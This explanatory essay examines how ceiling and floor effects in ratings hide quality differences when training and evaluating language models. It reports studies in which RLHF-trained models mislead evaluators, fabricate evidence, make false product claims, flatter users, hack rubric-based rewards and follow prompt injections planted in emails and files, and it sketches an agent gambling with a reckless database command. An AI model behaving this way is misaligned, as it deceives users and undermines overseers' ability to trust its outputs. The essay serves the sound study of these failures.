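# Ceiling and floor effects in human and model feedback: what they hide and how to keep feedback sensitive

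## How a difference in quality becomes a difference in feedback

A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd together at the top of a scale, so that the scale no longer separates the good from the very good. For example, when half the class gets full marks on an exam, the teacher can tell who passed but cannot rank the best students. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, as when preschool children take an intelligence test designed for adults.

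Ceiling and floor effects both occur in the feedback that developers collect on language models. People, or other models acting for them, rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to compare systems and train the next one. When two answers differ in quality but get the same rating, anyone who sees only the ratings can't tell that the answers differ.

*Latent quality* is how good an output is on the dimension of interest, such as the accuracy of a summary. Nobody observes it directly, but the rating is supposed to reflect it. The *response function* is the curve that maps latent quality to the expected rating, and its slope is the sensitivity of the feedback. The *ceiling* and the *floor* are the regions of high and low quality where this curve is flat or nearly flat. *Saturation* occurs when outputs of different quality fall in one of these regions and receive the same or nearly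 the same feedback.

Dictionary definitions of a ceiling effect usually mention a "bunching" of scores near the limit. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) formalizes this mathematically. As a score approaches its limit, the same increase in the underlying quantity changes it less and less, and the change shrinks to zero. For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and quality is measured in log-odds, one of the curves the paper considers. A one-unit improvement then raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a score of 0.99 only to 0.996.

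### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of a system's outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A rater scores each output on a Likert scale, meaning a rating scale with a few ordered categories, here 1 to 5. The rater gives a 1 to anything below −1.5, a 2 from there to −0.5, a 3 up to 0.5, a 4 up to 1.5 and a 5 to everything above. This rater never tires and never makes a mistake. If the system's mean quality is μ, its expected rating is

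$$1 + \Phi(\mu+1.5) + \Phi(\mu+0.5) + \Phi(\mu-0.5) + \Phi(\mu-1.5)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Each Φ term is the share of outputs that clear one of the four cut points. Now let the system improve in equal steps.

| Mean quality | Share of outputs rated 5 | Mean rating | Rise from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 3.00 | |
| 1 | 30.9% | 3.93 | 0.93 |
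| 2 | 69.1% | 4.62 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 4.93 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 4.994 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 4.9998 | 0.006 |

The system improves by the same amount in every row, but the last step raises the mean rating by only about 1/150 as much as the first. Someone who watched only the mean rating would conclude that progress had nearly stopped at a mean quality of 3.

This happens because the scale has no cut point above 1.5. Five categories are coarse everywhere, so outputs of quality 0 and 0.4 both get a 3. In the middle of the scale, averaging over many outputs still reveals a small improvement, because the improvement moves some of them past the next cut point. But outputs of quality 1.6 and 4 all get a 5, so averaging over more of them doesn't reveal the difference.

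The floor has the same effect in reverse. As mean quality falls from 0 to −5 in steps of 1, the mean rating falls to 2.07, 1.38, 1.07, 1.006 and 1.0002, and each drop equals the gain the table shows for the matching step up. The floor matters most for a system that is improving, because a very poor system that climbs from −5 to −4 raises its mean rating by only 0.006 of a point.

Pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs, does not remove the floor if the judge may declare a tie. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), four language models compared pairs of machine-written text samples. MiniMax-M3 often called both samples poor. It had a high *tie rate*, the share of pairs given equal scores, and its ranking of the text generators barely correlated with the ranking by human evaluators. Nemotron, another of the four models, reached a rank correlation of 0.67 with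 the same evaluators.

### Bias, noise and real equality

Saturation means that the response function is flat, so training on the scores doesn't push the system in any direction. A biased response function slopes in the wrong direction. If raters like long answers, for example, padding an answer can raise its score while making it worse, and training on those scores then pushes the system toward padding.

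Noise is scatter around the curve, as when one rater gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 5. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, but it can't reveal a difference in quality where the curve is perfectly flat. Where the curve is nearly flat, more ratings do help, but the number needed rises steeply as the curve flattens. In the worked example, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting one step of improvement at the 5% significance level needs about 17 ratings per system for the step from 0 to 1, about 155 for the step from 3 to 4, and about 1,450 for the step from 4 to 5.

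Ratings also become more uniform near the ends of a scale, which partly offsets the loss of sensitivity there. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, worked out how much the mean rating on a bounded scale limits the spread. On a 1 to 5 scale, the standard deviation can reach 2 when the mean is 3, but it cannot exceed about 0.62 when the mean is 4.9. A given difference in ratings therefore tends to be easier to detect near an end of the scale. But a given difference in quality produces a smaller difference in ratings there, and in the worked example that loss outweighs the gain from the smaller spread.

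Real equality is the hardest of the three to tell from saturation, because both produce the same data. In one disputed case, Schnall reported in 2008 that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference between the groups, but its participants gave higher ratings overall, and Schnall argued that a ceiling effect had hidden the difference. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways and concluded that the ceiling could not explain the failure to replicate. Šimkovic and Träuble point out that the two sides never agreed on how to measure a ceiling's impact.

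Two language models can differ in ability and still give equally good answers to a question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of "arena" votes, in which users put a question to two anonymous models and then pick a winner or declare a draw. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were roughly a third more common on questions that a language model had labelled very easy or highly objective, and they were almost unrelated to how close the two models stood in the rankings. Rating systems normally treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally able and move their ratings closer together. Skipping those updates improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. A rater who ties two correct answers to a trivial question has made no error, because the answers are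 equally good. A developer who gets many such ties needs harder questions, since a finer scale would not help.

One check is to give the same scorer more varied material. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), model judges (language models prompted to score or compare outputs) gave bunched scores to reference answers, which were good by design. The researchers then had a subset of the judges score real system outputs in translation and summarization. Every judge's scores had a lower average and a wider spread. The researchers took this as confirmation that the judges could discriminate and that the references had been uniformly good. That is a reasonable reading, but the result shows only that the judges' scores change with quality over some part of the range. The same judges might still be unable to separate two excellent translations.

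### Five places where a difference can be lost

A difference in quality between outputs can be lost at five points before it affects the trained model. The rater may not perceive it, the scale may have no room for it, the rater may stop making the effort, the learned scorer may give the outputs nearly the same score, or the training step may discard it.

**Perception.** A rater who reads two programs without running them may not notice that one of them crashes on empty input. What raters notice also depends on what they are asked to look for. In the human comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for model judges in seven languages, annotators declared a tie 13.8% of the time on overall quality, 72.4% on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety. Many of the safety ties are probably real, since most answers to ordinary questions are harmless. The truthfulness ties are harder to interpret. Their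 rate ranges from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. The models' answers may differ more in truthfulness in Yoruba, or the annotators may have checked facts with different degrees of care, and tie rates alone are not enough to tell which.

A pass/fail mark leaves the least room to show a difference in quality. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question, but its accuracy can stay at zero because some wrong answer remains slightly more probable. More categories do not guarantee more room. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari et al., 2026), a model judge scored summaries from 1 to 10, and the average score for avoiding invented content was at least 9.97 for all five models on all three public datasets.

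Human raters also shift the ends of the scale, because they rate items relative to what they have recently seen or heard (a range effect). According to *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), raters develop a relative scale as they go, and the previous item can pull the next rating toward it or push it away. An annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective and got lower subjectivity scores.

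The clearest numbers come from synthetic speech. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 systems together on a five-point scale. New listeners then rated only the top 11, five of which were natural speech. Nobody had given a sample from these 11 systems a 1 in the original test, but many of the new listeners did, and the score of the lowest-rated system fell by 1.28 points. The number of pairs of systems with a statistically significant difference rose from 2 to 25, out of a possible 55, although each system received only about a quarter more ratings. The listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, and still gave high marks more often than low ones.

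How good an answer must be to reach the ceiling depends on the other answers in the session as well as on the scale. A rater who has just read twenty bad answers gives the top mark more readily. Average ratings from different sessions are therefore poor evidence of progress, because raters' standards can rise as systems improve. Cooper and Yamagishi note that published ratings of one speech system, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in 2022, though the system had not become worse. The range effect is only one possible explanation, because the tests also differed in many other ways.

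Telling two good answers apart takes more effort than telling a good one from a bad one, so a tired rater may give both good answers the usual mark.

**The learned scorer.** People cannot rate the huge number of outputs that a model produces during training, so developers train a *reward model* to imitate their judgments and give each output a numerical score. As *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes, there are two popular ways to do it. With ratings, the reward model learns by regression to predict the number that a person would give. With comparisons, it usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

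$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is steep at zero and flat at both ends. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all pairs. Pairs in which the preferred response already scores much higher contribute little. Only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, as Zhao shows.

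Either method can pass on a flat region or create a new one. A regression model trained on ratings that give every good answer a 5 learns to predict a 5 for all of them. The basic Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", and *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the HelpSteer2-Preference data leave out pairs that annotators found indistinguishable. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the scores of reward models and model judges agree significantly less with human ratings on answers that people had rated as similar in quality. The researchers suspect that the scorers learned mostly from clearly different answers. Some of that drop would occur even if the scorers were just as accurate on these answers, because a correlation shrinks when the range of quality shrinks.

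Developers then use these scores to train the *policy*, the model that writes the responses. The scorer grades each response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers often limit how far the policy moves from the model it started as by penalizing the *KL divergence*, a measure of that change. Zhao derives the ideal result of this procedure, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Two responses with the same score get the same multiplier, so the better one stays exactly as likely, relative to the worse one, as it was before training.

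Many current methods score responses against each other. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a *rollout group* of several responses, and each response gets an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where R_i is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Developers first used the method with a reward model and now also use it with direct checks of correctness and with model judges. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for example, a judge scores four responses per prompt from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. On open-ended tasks it is also common to have a grader score each response on several dimensions of a *rubric*, a list of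 weighted criteria, and to combine the results into one reward, as *SetGRPO* (2026) describes.

If all four responses get a 9, every reward equals the mean and the group gives the policy no training signal, whether or not the responses were equally good. Four scores of 2 have the same effect. Some methods drop such groups. For example, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group in its mathematics training only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This rule is sensible when the check is exact, but with a saturated judge it would discard groups whose responses differed in quality.

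A group that is almost tied causes a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 10 give the last response an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, and scores of 3, 3, 3 and 9 give exactly the same advantages. Near the ceiling, a one-point gap may be just the judge's noise, but the policy learns from it as if it were the difference between a poor answer and an excellent one.

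## Failures that stay hidden when raters are already satisfied

Once answers are good enough to get the top mark, training no longer favours the better ones. Which answers become common may then depend on the model's tendencies from before training, or on a small preference in the scorer for length, confidence or agreement.

Small preferences can have a large effect when raters are already satisfied. In the ideal result of training described above, the odds of one response against another change by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.05, and a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for agreeing with the user. A correct answer that contradicts the user then scores 0.8 points higher than a wrong answer that agrees with the user, and training all but eliminates the wrong answer. But if the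 wrong answer looks good enough to earn the full point for correctness too, the scores differ only by the 0.2 points for agreement, and the odds shift toward the wrong answer by a factor of e^4, or about 55. A model that gave the wrong answer 20% of the time before training now gives it 93% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this kind of drift in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a reward learned from human judgments.) They also covered best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. If a fifth of a model's answers contain padding, and padding slightly raises the score of answers that would otherwise tie, the best of 16 is a padded answer 97% of the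 time.

Their analysis also implies that exact ties do no harm by themselves, because a behaviour becomes more common only if it correlates with higher reward among the original model's answers. The 0.2 points in the example are a bias that was there all along, but it did no visible harm as long as correctness still earned extra points.

Scores can also look saturated when nobody measured the relevant criterion. In that case, they are flat at every level of quality, not only near the top. Harder questions or a finer scale may fix saturation, but they don't help if raters weren't asked about accuracy.

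### Wrong answers that convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems, which had 34 tests each on average. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments.

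They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs on 250 questions per task. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
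|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness hardly rose in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls the result a "performance illusion" and reports that correctness changed by −1.8 points where approval rose by 9.4. Reduced effort does not explain the evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

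The trained question-answerer made up more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programmer wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

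In the programming task, saturation was built into the reward. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, so one that passed only those two scored as high as a perfect program. The researchers chose this rule to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the model's programs became more correct and its errors misled people far less often.

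The question-answering results are harder to classify, because the reward models were saturated if they scored a convincing wrong answer the same as a sound one, but biased if they scored it higher. The human verdicts fit either explanation, since each evaluator only marked an answer as right or wrong. One reason to suspect some bias is that people tend to judge text as truer when it is easier to read, according to psychological evidence reviewed in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Elangovan, Liu and colleagues also found that 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used Likert ratings to assess factual correctness and completeness, which leaves those assessments open to the same effect.

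Later work has found larger effects in a setting where the rater can't check the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features while the customer saw only the price. After RLHF for customer satisfaction, more than 80% of responses got a perfect 5. When the table didn't give the value of a feature the customer wanted, the share of responses claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates of the truth, measured from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims.

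The training problem here is mainly bias. A customer who is falsely told that the cheapest product has the feature they want is likely to be happier than one who is told the truth, so training on satisfaction ratings reinforces the false claim. The customer also can't see the truth when giving the rating. Saturation makes the system harder to monitor, because when four out of five responses get a 5, a high rating is very weak evidence that a response was honest.

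In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for persuading its listener. The model learned misleading shortcuts, and training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. The researchers tried describing honest strategies in the prompt and training the model on honest examples first, but neither protection held up reliably when only the outcome was rewarded. The model's methods were an unmeasured criterion, because the reward did not depend on them.

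### Excess agreeableness

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover things like mathematics, coding and chat performance, had been generally positive. In a small A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, users had seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but no evaluation used to approve launches measured it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the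 testers' impressions and launched the new version.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Although everything scored well and the failure remained hidden, the evidence points to biased user feedback and the lack of a sycophancy measurement rather than a ceiling effect. A saturated A/B test would have shown little difference between the versions, but OpenAI says it launched the update because users' signals were positive. The offline evaluations may also have been saturated, but OpenAI published no scores that would show whether they were.

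Shapira and colleagues found the same bias in public reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set of samples made agreement with the user's error more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. If the scores had merely been saturated, more sampling would not have changed how often the chosen response agreed with the user.

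### A worse version with a better score

A decline in quality is easy to miss when most ratings are already at the top of the scale. In the earlier worked example, an evaluator who collects 50 ratings of each version has only about a 36% chance of detecting a drop in mean quality from 4 to 3.

Scores can also rise while quality falls. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a model judge's yes-or-no verdict on each rubric criterion. The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a separate panel of three frontier models.

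With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing to the end or very near it. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, so choosing the version with the highest training reward would have meant choosing a worse one. In the medical run, all three panel members at first rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, and this share grew to 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score did not fall back in the same way.

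The total reward was still rising, so it had not saturated. But each yes/no criterion also has a ceiling, and the judges often set it too low. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for a response that met only some of them, so adding the missing parts would not raise the score on that criterion. Most of the remaining cases were plain errors, such as crediting a claim that the response never made.

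A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run that used one, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

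The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that penalize errors or other undesirable content carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but can't list every false statement that a model might add. So if a response adds five claims, two that meet a criterion and three that are false, it usually gains reward.

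Training moved the model in that direction. It met 42.5% of the "contains something" criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while the figure for criteria that penalize errors fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, versions of the model that met more of the "contains something" criteria also tended to make more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria a version met, which suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

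The rubric failed to measure something important. The overall rubric score of 42.5% was far from the ceiling, although single items can saturate. The researchers describe the link between the rubric's balance and the drop in quality as correlational because they did not train on a rebalanced rubric. The 78.4% also depends on how the judges weighed brevity and accuracy. They had instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have favoured the original less often, but an increase in false medical claims is a drawback either way.

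### Rating inflation

In online marketplaces, ratings have risen until nearly all of them are at the top. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large labour market in which employers rate freelancers from 1 to 5 stars. At the start of 2007, 33% of completed contracts got 5 stars and the average was 3.74. By May 2016, 85% got 5 stars and the average was 4.85. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data. They also cite eBay, where the median seller had 100% positive feedback, and UberX in Chicago, where nearly 90% of trips in early 2017 got 5 stars.

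Ratings may have risen because freelancers got better, so the researchers looked for other measures of satisfaction. They trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of early reviews and applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings also rose, but by much less than the actual ratings, and the researchers estimate that more than half of the rise over six years was inflation. For instance, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

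The platform also began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave a public rating of 4 stars or more. After the platform changed the private question to a 0-to-10 scale, private scores fell over several months while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Someone who looked only at the public ratings would have missed the decline in satisfaction.

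The platform began publishing average private feedback scores ten months after it started collecting them. The scores immediately started rising, although the tone of the written reviews barely changed. Freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given them a low private score, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for the rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects. As low ratings became rare, each one did more damage, which made employers even more reluctant to give them.

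This is saturation, and its cause is unusually clear. Employers noticed the differences and reported them in private, but in public they lowered the standard for 5 stars until most contracts met it. Annotators who rate a language model's answers aren't protecting anyone's livelihood, so this pressure is probably weaker in AI feedback.

Inflated ratings can still contain some information. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. When almost every rating is positive, a few negative ones are informative. But sorting sellers into types is easier than ranking the good ones, and a developer comparing two strong language models usually needs to rank them.

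## Failures that stay hidden when raters are already unhappy

On a scale from 1 to 5, a rambling, useless answer gets a 1, and so does an answer that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, so the lowest mark hides how severe a failure is. It also hides progress, because a system can improve from nonsense to nearly correct answers without getting a 2, and it hides any further harm the system does after its first mistake.

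Researchers have studied floor effects much less than ceiling effects. Recent work shows what pass/fail safety labels leave out, and older psychology experiments measured how people respond to growing losses. But the argument that a floor encourages recklessness rests mainly on arithmetic and economics. Direct evidence about unhappy users who stop giving feedback is also hard to find.

### Near misses

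Partial progress can go unrecorded when raters are allowed to skip comparisons between bad responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences between model responses, annotators could mark a pair as "neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The guidelines reserved this option for egregious cases, in which both responses would score 1 or 2 for helpfulness. But if one response deserves a 1 and the other a 2, the label hides the difference. A model that is just starting to learn a hard task may produce many such pairs. Training loses the same kind of information when every response in a rollout group fails.

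Arena voters have a similar option. Of the votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. A "both are bad" vote is more informative than a tie because it shows that neither answer met the voter's threshold, but it doesn't show which answer came closer. The share of these votes rose, and the paper attributes to the voters the part of the rise that it can't explain by changes in the prompts, models and interface. If voters raise their thresholds, answers that they would once have ranked fall below the floor.

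### Why a failed agent may gamble

Suppose an AI agent earns +1 for completing a task and −1 for any failure. It is trying to repair a database, and the repair has failed. If it stops, it gets −1. It could instead run a reckless command that has a 5% chance of rescuing the task. The expected reward for running the command is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.90, which is higher than the reward for stopping.

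If half of the failed gambles destroy data, and the scorer gives those outcomes −10 instead of −1, the gamble is worth 0.05 − 0.475 − 4.75, or about −5.2, and stopping scores higher. The table also covers a gamble that rarely does damage.

| Score for serious damage | Stop | Gamble, if 50% of failed gambles do damage | Gamble, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, like any failure | −1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
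| −10 | −1 | −5.18 | −0.99 |
| −1,000 | −1 | −475 | −10.4 |

When damage is common, a small extra penalty is enough, because any rating for damage below about −1.21 makes stopping the better choice. When only 1% of failed gambles do damage, the rating has to be below about −11.5. A scale that goes down only to −10 would therefore still encourage the agent to take a small risk of disaster.

Training reinforces gambling even if the agent hasn't worked any of this out, because an occasional lucky rescue gives gambling a higher average reward than stopping.

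Another fix is to penalize the agent less for stopping. If it gets −0.5 for stopping and reporting the problem, it no longer gains from the gamble, and nobody has to measure the damage. But it will also give up on any task where its chance of success is below 25%, even when trying would be harmless.

### Marginal deterrence

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970) explains why criminal law can't set every penalty at the maximum. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker faces no extra penalty for murder. The law needs *marginal deterrence*, an extra penalty for doing something worse. The failed agent is in the thief's position because it has already incurred the largest penalty available.

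Stigler adds that convicting innocent people weakens marginal deterrence. A scorer that often fails good work should have a similar effect, because it reduces the advantage of careful behaviour over careless behaviour.

Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1989; journal version 1992) analyses people who choose between several harmful acts. Some will offend whatever the penalty, but penalties that rise with harm can steer them toward less harmful acts. This assumes that offenders are equally likely to get caught whichever act they choose. If the authorities can direct their effort at particular acts, the best penalties are the same for every act.

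Equal penalties can still deter worse acts more strongly if the authorities catch those acts more often. Likewise, a developer who can't go below a fixed lowest score could check more thoroughly for the worst failures. But this only helps if some failures would otherwise be missed. In the database example, the scorer already catches every failure, so the developer would need a bigger penalty for damage or a smaller one for stopping.

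### Insensitivity to the size of a loss

Even when a scale has more room at the bottom, raters may not use it in proportion to the harm. People's reactions often grow less than the losses do, which psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students about Rwandan refugees who would die without clean water. A country could send a plane with purification equipment that would keep about 1,500 people in a camp alive each day. The camp held 11,000 people in some scenarios and 250,000 in others.

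On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one. They chose to send the plane to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large one 59% of the time. The researchers left out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp.

The result depends on how researchers ask the question. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, ran five replications with 4,799 people in total. Both replications of the plane study found numbing. The other three repeated an earlier study by the same team, in which people compared aid for one of the camps with an unrelated jobs or transport programme. All three found the opposite effect, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk.

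Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe an experiment on war deaths, in which the perceived size of a war grew with the death toll raised to the power 0.32, so ten times as many deaths made a war seem only about twice as large. When participants saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making perceived size almost proportional to the toll.

Annotators may not judge AI failures exactly as students judge wars. If they did, they would treat damage as only about nine times as bad as an ordinary failure when it was actually 1,000 times as bad. With a penalty of −9, the gamble that does damage 1% of the time would still beat stopping.

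### Reward clipping in Atari games

DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, deliberately limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so losing 1 point counted the same as losing 1,000. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), all DQN variants up to that point did the same.

Researchers clipped rewards because scores differ enormously between Atari games, and larger rewards produce larger training updates, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that works for every game. But *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that with clipping, the agent no longer pursued the score that researchers used to evaluate it. It learned to collect many rewards, whatever their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this suits the design of many Atari games, which helps explain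 why clipping worked so well.

The 2016 paper replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that tracks the scale of the values an agent is learning and adjusts to it. Rescaling shrinks everything by the same factor, so a large loss stays large relative to a small one. Pop-Art kept typical updates within a narrower range than clipping did, and overall performance stayed about the same. In the game Time Pilot, the agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points.

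Removing the clipping alone would not have worked. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained each agent on 57 games at once. Without clipping, the agents that lacked Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half the games.

### Pass/fail labels and severity scales

A pass/fail safety label gives every failure the same lowest score. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) collected 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and annotators labelled each one as safe or as low, medium or high in severity. Of the 141 harmful responses, 95 were low, 39 medium and 7 high. A pass/fail count would still be 141 if all of them had been high in severity.

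With agents, the pass/fail check can also miss harm. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested agents that handle email, calendars and files by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. The benchmark normally records only whether the attack succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley instead graded the agent's actions on a seven-level scale that starts at no harm, rises through irreversible damage to the user's own files and then harm to other people, and ends at a chain of increasingly harmful actions. With no defence in place, the benchmark counted 48% of attacks on GPT-4o mini as successful, but the agent took a harmful action in 70% of episodes.

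One defence removed dangerous tools and cut the attacks' measured success rate from 40% to zero. In one episode, however, the agent could no longer send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the information in the event. Another defence, which marked off untrusted text, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the top two levels rose from one to three. With about 50 episodes in each condition, that rise could easily be chance, but the pass/fail rate would not have shown it even if it were real.

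In the same study, three frontier models graded the episodes from a plain description and mostly agreed with the rule-based grades. But all three graded every escalating chain on its first serious step, such as sending data to an outsider, and did not count the damage that followed. The study had only a few such chains, so this evidence is limited.

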